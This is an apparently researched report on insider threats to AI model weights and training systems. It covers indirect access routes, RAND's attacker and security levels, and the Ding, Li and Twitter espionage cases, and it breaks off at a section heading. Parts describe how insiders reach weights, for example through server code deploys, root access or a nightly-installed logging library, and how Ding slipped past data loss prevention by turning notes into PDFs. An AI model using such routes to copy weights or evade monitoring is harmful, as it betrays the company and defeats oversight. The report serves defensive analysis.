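# Insider risk to AI model weights and training systems from engineering staff

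## What engineers at an AI company can reach, and how access is misused

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems will misuse that access. At a company that builds advanced AI models, the two main concerns are exfiltration and sabotage. Exfiltration is moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission, such as by copying a model and taking it to a competitor or a foreign government. Sabotage includes stopping or degrading a model's training, or secretly altering the resulting model.

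Insider risk at an AI company comes from non-research engineers as well as from the researchers who design its models. These engineers, some of them contractors, work in software, reliability, product, IT, security and data centres. They write the code and run the servers and networks that the company uses to train its models and serve them to customers. The damage one of them could do depends first on what the job lets that person access.

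### Weights, and where the copies sit

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Training is the long process of adjusting them, and anyone with a copy of the finished set can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why this makes them such a good target. Producing weights takes enormous computing power, training data and technical tricks; training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture (the structure that exists before training begins) from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The owner cannot take back a leaked model. By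 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

The weights of a leading model are hard to steal quickly because they fill terabytes of storage. A two-terabyte file takes almost four and a half hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second. Theft on that scale leaves traces, and a company can slow it further with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time.

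The training infrastructure consists of the chips, networks, storage, scheduling software and code that a company uses to train a model. Copies of the weights end up in several parts of this infrastructure and outside it. The details vary by company, but the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Place | What sits there | Engineers whose work touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | The weights as they change, plus regular saved copies (checkpoints) in case the run crashes | Cluster reliability, scheduling, network and hardware engineers |
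| Storage | Checkpoints, finished models, backups | Storage and backup engineers, cloud administrators |
| Inference servers | Working copies of released models, in the memory of the machines that answer users | Product and deployment engineers, on-call reliability engineers |
| Research machines | Copies for experiments, testing and debugging | Mostly researchers, plus the engineers who maintain their tools |

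Inference servers are hard to protect because customers expect them to be online at all hours, which RAND says limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model. On research machines, someone may copy the weights to fix a bug and then leave the copy in place, perhaps with looser permissions than the original. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as one route to theft.

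### Three kinds of reach

Some people can open the weight files directly. Others cannot, but have indirect access because they administer or deploy code to the machines that hold the weights. A larger group can see only documents and source code. Companies that count who has access tend to count only people with direct access, because a permission list identifies them.

To find out how many people could steal its newest model, a hypothetical company checks the permission list for the storage folder and finds forty names.

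An engineer who works on the chat product is not on the list of those permitted to read the model weights. But the inference server has to load the weights, so it has its own account with permission to read them, and any code she deploys to that server runs with the same permission. A few lines hidden in a routine update could read the weights out of memory and send them off in small pieces. The list shows the server as one account and omits the 300 engineers who can change what it runs.

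Server administrators have another way to get access. To install patches and replace failed disks, they need root, an account that bypasses ordinary file permissions. With root, they can copy a disk without opening the folder. They can also copy the contents of memory, unless the hardware keeps it encrypted even from them. If the company has sixty such administrators, all sixty could have this access without being on the list of forty.

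Access to documents and source code is often harmless, but it can give an engineer a way to reach the weights. Suppose an engineer with no login to any live machine maintains a small logging library, and the inference server installs the newest version every night. If nobody checks her changes, she can run code next to the weights within a day. Even read-only access to source code may be enough if a colleague has left a working password in a file. RAND's list of routes to theft includes both the code that an organisation builds into its own systems and the use of exposed credentials.

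At the invented company, forty people can read the weights directly, and 400 could get at them if none of the groups overlap. That count excludes access through log libraries. The figures are made up, but servers ordinarily allow this kind of indirect access.

Computer security has several terms for describing ways to reduce the larger number. Production access is the ability to read from, change or run commands on live systems. An engineer who has it all the time, whether or not the current task requires it, has standing access. The alternative is just-in-time access, which a system grants on request for one task and withdraws after a set time. It follows the principle of least privilege, under which each person and program gets only the access its task requires. Under multi-party authorization, which some companies call two-party control, a sensitive action runs only after at least one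 other person approves it. Because servers can fail when no approver is available, most such schemes keep a break-glass route, an emergency way around the normal approval that leaves a log for later review.

With these controls in place, the useful count of access is the number of people who could currently reach the weights without anyone else's approval. Under just-in-time access, 300 engineers may be eligible to deploy while only a handful can do so at any one moment. Under multi-party authorization, all 300 can still propose a change, but a thief needs either an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

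Sabotage needs to be counted separately from weight theft. Someone who can alter the training code or the scheduler can spoil a training run without reading the weights. Sabotage also doesn't require moving data out of the network, so neither the size of the weight files nor a limit on outbound data prevents it.

### Volunteers, recruits, the coerced and the impostors

An insider here means anyone who misuses authorised access. This excludes employees who carelessly reveal information at a conference, which also causes leaks but is a different problem.

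Volunteers act on their own initiative, out of anger, greed or conviction, and may look for a buyer only afterwards. Recruited insiders act for an outsider, such as a competitor or an intelligence service, that approached them and offered something in return. Coerced insiders act under threat, perhaps to their families. Others are attackers from the start, who take the job under a false identity to get access.

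RAND's list has close equivalents under the heading "human intelligence", the espionage term for working through people. The heading covers bribes and cooperation, extortion, and "candidate placement", in which an attacker plants a job applicant, who may use a real name. Volunteers have no separate entry there because nobody sends them, but disgruntled employees appear elsewhere in the framework as a type of attacker.

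The differences affect when a company can detect the threat. An impostor is already lying when they apply, so applicant screening can in principle catch them. Someone who joins honestly and receives an offer or a threat three years later had nothing to hide when the company screened them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors about both problems in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November, ahead of its stock-market listing. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic wrote there that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have legal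 reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a document, so this warning is weak evidence that any pressure has occurred. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it reports something that has already happened, but it does not establish that any of these applicants were hired.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* that the company's count of attempts to get hired roughly doubled within a year. CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, said applicants use AI to make invented work histories harder to spot. The count may include several attempts by the same person, and it leaves out applicants who fooled the company. It shows that technology companies receive many applications from impostors, but not how many impostors are hired or whether they would be after an AI model rather than a salary.

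Outsiders who trick an employee into giving up a password or login session can use that employee's account and look just like an insider in the logs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, describes campaigns of this kind that the security company Proofpoint identified. The hackers posed as prominent figures to approach US policy researchers, then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts. The Anthropic employee was one of the identities the hackers used, and no insider took part.

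The distinction between stolen accounts and malicious employees matters because some defenses work against only one of them. Requiring employees to plug in a physical security key to log in protects against much password theft, but it doesn't stop an employee from misusing their own access. Narrower access helps against both, because a thief who takes over an engineer's account can reach whatever that engineer could.

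### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the vocabulary that companies and governments use to discuss protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. The study has a three-part framework based on published records of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts. The experts were eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, six other senior staff at those companies, six government specialists, six security experts from the wider industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

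The RAND report sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skills behind an operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

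RAND used the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a company needs against the attacker class with the same number. SL1 is meant for amateurs, SL3 for criminal syndicates and similar groups, and SL5 for the most heavily resourced operations of the most capable states. The defence against a route belongs at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that route.

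Each score is a rough judgement of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

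RAND's experts came close to a consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. RAND stresses that insiders are a concern across many of the nine categories, not only human intelligence. This fits the examples above, where the engineer's route to the weights was a software update or a disk. But the experts' answers varied widely when RAND asked how feasible the human-intelligence routes were. Given that disagreement, and because only two of the 32 experts were insider-threat specialists, their near-consensus is better evidence that experts are concerned about insiders than of how often insider attacks occur.

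Disgruntled employees fall into OC3, alongside hackers and terrorists, so SL3 is roughly the first level that accounts for a lone insider. A company at SL3 is not necessarily safe from insiders, because an engineer recruited by a major intelligence service has the service's money, tools and patience, and belongs with the attackers at the top of the scale.

RAND also argues for letting fewer people read weights. People and programs use weights constantly, but most uses do not require the freedom to read the whole file. A company can offer an interface that runs the model and returns answers without letting anyone copy the weights. If that is right, most staff could lose direct access and still do their jobs. The argument is weaker for indirect access, because somebody has to maintain the machines behind the interface.

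The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report. Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews and objected that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 is less open to dispute. In it, according to Faisal, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no leading developer meets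 that bar.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not attacks on a model's integrity or availability. A rating of SL3 or SL4 therefore doesn't measure how well a company could stop an engineer from sabotaging a training run.

### Know-how is harder to confine

Besides weights, insiders can steal what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. RAND extended its framework to cover them in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Someone who steals the methods behind a few years of that progress can reach the same performance with much less hardware.

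They identify 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Insights have a separate scale largely because they differ physically from weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and the size of the files makes theft slow. An insight may be only a sentence or a few lines of code. It is stored in source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. It can leak through a conversation or a glance at someone's screen, and egress limits cannot stop an engineer from leaving with it in memory.

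For non-research staff, this changes the order of the three kinds of access. Access to documents and source code is the most direct way to get the know-how, though the least direct way to get the weights, and many more people have it. RAND observed in 2024 that far more people, including the engineers who make models run efficiently, need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

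Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that each complete insight exists in fewer places and fewer people know all of it. At the two lowest levels, this amounts to good corporate practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. The researchers expect the top two levels to require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of it perhaps with government help. These measures would change working life considerably. A company may reasonably choose, for example, SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, but stolen weights can themselves reveal some of the methods used to make them.

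Some companies already restrict access to parts of their buildings. Constantin, drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a building for Meta's Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. These barriers mainly keep people from overhearing conversations or seeing screens, and an engineer who can log in to the servers remotely can bypass them.

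### How many people

Public headcount figures are rough. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,000 around June 2026, when the company confirmed its confidential draft filing for a stock-market listing. The number is rounded and comes from a secondary source, but it is good enough for an order of magnitude.

The headcount of 5,000 does not show how many people can reach the weights. It includes lawyers, salespeople and recruiters, who may have little or no technical access. It may also leave out contractors, staff at the cloud companies whose data centres hold the machines, and vendors with access to information, whom RAND lists as a route of attack. The headcount is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of people with access, and an estimate based on some plausible fraction of it would still be a guess.

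Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). If all 56 still worked there, that would be about one for every ninety employees. The growth shows that the company takes the threat more seriously than it did two years ago, but not whether it has found more spies or has simply become a more valuable target.

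## Google and xAI: employees who copied files before leaving

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential documents on the company's AI data centres to a personal account. Google found the copies only after he gave notice. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, and the judge let that part of the verdict stand. Ding is appealing. Some details of the case are allegations found only in the indictment.

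### The Google job and the Chinese companies

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his duties included writing code that let GPUs, the chips most AI developers buy for training, run efficiently. The job let him read confidential material on the machines, the software that managed them and the AI models they ran.

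Ding began uploading files on 21 May 2022. He started looking for work in China the same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By mid-June the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young AI company, had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded another company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it. He kept his Google job throughout and didn't tell Google about either company.

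The indictment contains no allegation that Rongshu asked Ding for files, and he started copying them three weeks before the emails about the job. This suggests he acted on his own initiative. But prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded roughly 50 trade-secret documents around the time Rongshu hired him and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

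### How the files left the network

Google had a data loss prevention system, software that monitors and records certain transfers in and out of a network. Ding copied text and diagrams from documents into the Apple Notes app on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. This evaded the system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A detector that looks for a known file or a confidentiality label would have little to match in a newly created PDF.

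Many of Google's other defences checked that a person on the premises or the network was an employee. Google had guards and badge readers, allowed only registered devices to connect, and required two-factor authentication at login. These checks did not stop Ding, who had a valid badge, a registered laptop and his own account.

The files were also tiny compared with model weights. Even at a megabyte a page, 2,000 pages would total two gigabytes, a thousandth the size of a two-terabyte weight file. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in 16 seconds, and Ding spread his uploads over months. An egress limit strict enough to catch those uploads would also block ordinary work.

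### Chips, networking and cluster software

Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The indictment dates his last upload of confidential material slightly later, to 2 May 2023. It sorts the trade secrets into seven categories:

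- specifications for the main components of the TPU, a chip that Google designs for its own AI work
- the design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems
- the software that lets groups of TPUs share work
- the design and performance of Google's GPU machines and systems
- the software that lets groups of GPUs share work
- specifications for a chip on Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines
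- the networking software that runs on that card

None of the seven includes model weights, so nobody could have used these documents to run Google's Gemini models. They describe how to build and operate the kind of computer used to train such models, and prosecutors argued that they let Ding skip large parts of the design work. In November 2023, Ding sent colleagues a Zhisuan document containing a similar claim about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

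Prosecutors gave several figures for the size of the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged four counts and put the number of confidential files at more than 500. The 2025 version raised that to more than 1,000, and at trial a prosecutor said Ding had moved over 14,000 files. The figures may count different things, since the indictments cover only unique files with confidential content. The most useful figure for judging the harm is probably 105, the number of documents the government called trade secrets.

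### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google had noticed by 8 December, when an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention his earlier uploads, which Google had not yet found.

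On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after the affidavit.

On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched the history of his network activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had recorded these uploads but had not recognised them as theft, and it took three weeks to find them after questioning him on 8 December. If Google had searched his full history that day, it could have found the uploads before he downloaded the documents, although the documents had already left its network.

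Investigators then checked the cameras at his office and found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if he was at work. The last scan was on the day the investigator questioned him. The indictment describes an automated Google alert for when an employee badges in at one location while their account connects from another, but it does not indicate that the alert went off for Ding. A connection routed through the United States could have avoided triggering it.

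### The verdict, and why the judge reversed half of it

Prosecutors brought two charges against Ding for each of the seven categories, one for theft of trade secrets and one for economic espionage. The theft charges required proof that he intended the secrets to benefit someone other than Google and knew or intended that the theft would injure Google. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. Judge Vince Chhabria let him stay free until sentencing.

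The evidence of a link to the Chinese state consisted largely of Ding's plans for his company. He had circulated a presentation that cited national AI policy and prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo discussed selling to government agencies and universities.

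On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and found no proof of deliberate collusion with Beijing.

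The dates also weakened the prosecution's case. The espionage counts cover June 2022 to April 2023, but the presentation, the application and the memo all date from November or December 2023. A plan to sell to state bodies is weak evidence of what its author wanted up to eighteen months earlier. But the ruling rests on Ding's state of mind and does not decide whether the documents would have been useful to the Chinese state.

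The defence also argued more broadly that the 105 documents were not trade secrets, which would have defeated the theft counts as well. Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because it is secret. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, told the jury that Google had already published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". She compared what Ding had copied to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions that Google had spent on the rest. Her colleague Grant Fondo argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell any of the material.

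Ding's lawyers also said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Prosecutors maintained that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them. The jury sided with the prosecutors on the legal question, and Chhabria found that the evidence supported the theft verdict. Google's precautions were therefore reasonable in law, but a company can meet that standard and still give far too many people access. The defence had an incentive to choose the largest number available, and its figure applied to many of the copied files but not necessarily to the 105. If the figure is even roughly right, many people who had no part in designing these systems could have copied some of the same material.

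On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

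### xAI's allegations against a researcher

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked as a researcher developing and training its Grok model. The following account is xAI's, from a complaint it filed on 28 August 2025.

Li received about $7 million from selling xAI shares, in two payments on 23 and 25 July 2025. He copied trade secrets about Grok onto his own devices on the day of the second payment and resigned three days later. He had accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security software's logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

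xAI also alleges that Li admitted the theft in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note, with a criminal lawyer present. He then handed over devices and authorised xAI to search them. But xAI says that on 11 August he had changed the password to an important account containing the files, and that he failed to disclose other accounts. Li did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment.

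xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had not shown misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again in March with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed the amended suit too and did not allow another version, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Asking a candidate about past projects and working out where he would fit are routine parts of hiring, she reasoned, and do not amount to encouraging theft.

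Lin ruled on OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li was guilty. In June, Bloomberg Law still described his admission as an allegation by xAI, and its report did not give the status of the separate suit against him.

### Nineteen months and seventeen days

| Copying | Began | Company noticed | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's main uploads | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | About 19 months | Google learned of his investor pitch, then searched old logs |
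| Ding's later upload | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Six days at most | Google detected the upload |
| Li's copying (alleged) | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 17 days | xAI reviewed security logs |

Both the longest and the shortest delays in detection involved Ding. Perhaps he didn't use Apple Notes the second time, or uploads from China drew more attention, or Google had improved its monitoring by late 2023. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which. His case does show that a company can detect one transfer quickly after missing a thousand files copied by the same employee.

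These delays are little evidence of how long a typical theft goes unnoticed, because there are only two cases and a theft that nobody notices has no discovery date. Ding also gave himself away by speaking in public. If he hadn't, Google might have accepted his resignation and let him leave.

Even the shorter delays would be too long to protect model weights, which a thief with a fast connection could copy in hours. A company that checks its logs six or 17 days later may learn who took the model, but someone else could already be running it.

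Blocking uploads from work laptops to accounts Google did not manage would probably have done more to stop Ding than any other control available to the company, because all of his main uploads went to a personal account. That account was on Google's own cloud service, so the block would have had to distinguish staff accounts from personal ones, not just stop traffic to outside companies. Ding could still have photographed his screen, but copying 2,000 pages that way would have required many photographs.

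Least privilege might have reduced the theft without preventing it. Three of the seven categories concern TPUs, while the duties singled out in the indictment concern GPUs. If Ding did not need the TPU documents, Google could have denied him access to them, but he would still have had the GPU material, which he needed for his job.

If xAI's account is accurate, the equivalent control for Li would have been a block on copying company files to personal devices. Narrower access would have helped less, since someone who trains a model has to know how the training works. An immediate alert might have given xAI three days to act before he resigned, but trials of monitoring are needed to tell whether anyone would have noticed it among the false alarms.

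Revoking access when an employee leaves, as many companies do, would have been too late in both cases. Ding made his main uploads at least seven months before he resigned, and Li allegedly copied everything three days before he did. Multi-party authorization is also a poor fit for design documents, because engineers open them all day and would soon approve each other's requests without looking. It suits rarer actions, such as exporting a set of weights.

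### How much the law deters

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received less than one year in total. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary that Rongshu offered him. He was sentenced more than four years after the first upload. An engineer considering a similar theft could reasonably expect that, if it were detected at all, the punishment would be modest and come years later.

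Beyond any sentence, Ding has lost his career at Google and spent two and a half years as a criminal defendant. A court may also be stricter with another defendant. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI product engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, and a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

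The prosecution also depended on timing. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if Google had learned of the investor conference two weeks later than it did, there might have been no trial. Criminal law is less of a deterrent to employees who plan to leave the country permanently and to impostors who work from abroad.

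Sanctions can reach companies connected to a thief even when the thief is abroad. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The measures block a MiraclePlus fund's US property and restrict its borrowing from American banks, according to the Treasury entry reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). The sanctions could make other investors, at least those who want to do business in the United States, ask where a founder's technology came from. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures", ABC News reports.

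The government first used this sanctions law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), so Ding had no earlier example to learn from. It is too early to know whether investors have changed their behaviour.

Civil law moves faster. xAI says it had Li's devices within a week of finding the copying and sued ten days after that. A civil claim is also a serious threat to someone who has just received $7 million. But a company that receives an employee's devices still cannot be sure it has every copy, as the alleged password change illustrates. Lin's decision also makes it difficult to win against the new employer, because the company needs evidence, beyond the employee's move, that the new employer encouraged the theft or used what the employee took.

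## Twitter in 2015 and OpenAI in 2026: spying cases against engineers

As far as the evidence shows, nobody had asked Linwei Ding for Google's files when he began copying them. In two other cases, at Twitter in 2015 and OpenAI in 2026, US prosecutors say an engineer was in contact with powerful people in Saudi Arabia. The FBI alleges that the Twitter engineer looked up thousands of users' private details for a Saudi official, using access his job did not require. Prosecutors accuse the OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, but have not charged him with acting for Saudi Arabia. Neither engineer has stood trial, though a jury convicted one of the Twitter engineer's colleagues.

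### From a media manager to an engineer

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, came to the United States on a Saudi scholarship in 2005 and studied computer science. He joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, responsible for keeping the service running. The case against him comes from a statement sworn in November 2019 by Letitia Wu, an FBI counterintelligence agent (*Criminal Complaint*). By then he had been out of the country for four years, and no court has tested her account.

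The Saudi official first got to know a different employee, Ahmad Abouammo, who helped prominent people in the Middle East use Twitter. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news personality's account, and the company gave Abouammo the task. In June he arranged an office tour for a group that included the official. Wu does not name the official, but BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter* identifies him as Bader al-Asaker, who ran the charity and private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince. He and Abouammo met again in London that December, and Abouammo left with a watch that he later tried to sell for at least $20,000. Within a week Abouammo was opening the account records of a well-known critic of the Saudi government.

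BuzzFeed News reports that Abouammo could open a few records but had far less access than a reliability engineer. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company that worked for the official's charity, telephoned Alzabarah. Three days later Alzabarah sent him a CV and the two had dinner. Almutairi posted a photograph of them and remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter. BuzzFeed News reports that Abouammo introduced the two men, but Wu does not allege this.

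On 13 May Alzabarah texted his wife that the office of a member of the royal family had asked him to come to Washington. He flew there the next day, stayed less than 12 hours and visited a house that a Saudi embassy employee had leased. Wu relies on the messages, phone records, taxi trips and what Alzabarah did next as evidence that he met the official, but cites no witness to a meeting.

His private notes, which the FBI found in his Apple account, suggest that he expected a reward and was not acting under threat. In one he wondered whether a Saudi government reward for information about terrorism might apply "to us". In July he wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future, complained that others had taken the credit, and said he had expected help with a matter concerning his father. The notes are translations, however, and the matter concerning his father is unclear.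 He had worked at Twitter for 18 months before Almutairi called, so a background check at hiring could not have found the connection.

### Six thousand accounts

The alleged lookups began on 21 May 2015, a week after the Washington trip and a day before Abouammo resigned. By 18 November Alzabarah had opened the private data of more than 6,000 users. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access, left over from earlier arrangements, to an internal tool called Profile Viewer. He had no business reason to use it, because his job of keeping the site running did not involve looking at individual accounts.

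He could see users' email addresses, phone numbers, devices and browsers, a log of everything they did on Twitter, and their IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is. This was more than Twitter gave governments that made emergency requests. Saudi police had made such requests about at least 33 of the accounts he opened, so the Saudi government was also asking Twitter for some of the information he was allegedly supplying in secret.

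The events of 6 June are the best evidence that the information reached the official. Between about 12:20 and 12:50 that afternoon, Alzabarah opened four accounts. At 5:33 the official saved a note about the same four people, including where one of them travelled and how another encrypted his connection. The official could not have got all this from Twitter's formal replies, because Saudi police had filed no request about two of the four, and the note listed a login by a third that happened after Twitter had replied about that user.

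On 14 June Alzabarah opened about 5,500 accounts in under 12 hours, about one every eight seconds. Wu thinks he may have used bulk searches. Since his job required no lookups, an alert set as low as 100 a day would have caught him with little risk of a false alarm, five and a half months before Twitter confronted him. But volume alerts are less effective against targeted lookups, and this one would have missed 21 May, when he opened only the account of the critic whom Abouammo had looked up. Removing the leftover permission would have prevented both kinds of lookup, apparently without affecting his work.

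It might not have stopped him altogether. Reliability engineers often have access to the machines and databases underneath such tools, and one of Alzabarah's former colleagues told BuzzFeed News that he was not surprised by how much detail Alzabarah could see. Querying a database directly would have taken more skill than typing names into Profile Viewer, and the queries might have been easier to notice.

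### The tip and the flight home

Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that Saudi Arabia had groomed an employee to spy on dissidents, according to a press report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2018). Wu does not explain how the company found out. If the report is right, Twitter, like Google in the Ding case, had records from which investigators could reconstruct the misuse but did not examine them until it received outside information. The company acted 195 days after the first alleged lookup.

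Managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing accounts without authorisation and said he had done it out of curiosity. They took his laptop, put him on leave and walked him out of the building at about half past four. FBI agents watched that evening as an associate drove him around and telephoned the Saudi official. The Saudi consul general in Los Angeles called him just after midnight. At seven that morning Alzabarah flew to Los Angeles with his wife and daughter, waited more than six hours for a connecting flight, and emailed his resignation to Twitter from the air.

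Twitter's action ended his access at once but also warned him before the FBI was ready to arrest him. The agents may not have had enough evidence that night, since much of what Wu cites came from later searches. A company that suspects a spy must choose between cutting off access immediately and giving investigators time to build a case. If the suspect can reach model weights, waiting is hard to justify, because he could copy them in the meantime. The company could narrow his access without telling him why, though an engineer would probably notice.

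Twitter has since restricted user information to staff whose duties require it, according to Wu. Because the change came after Alzabarah's case, it can't show whether he would have found another way. A former employee told BuzzFeed News that nobody had warned the media team that governments would approach them, a gap that permission settings could not fill. Yet a former colleague of Abouammo said that American, British and Israeli agencies had also pressed staff for private information.

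### What remains of the Abouammo verdict

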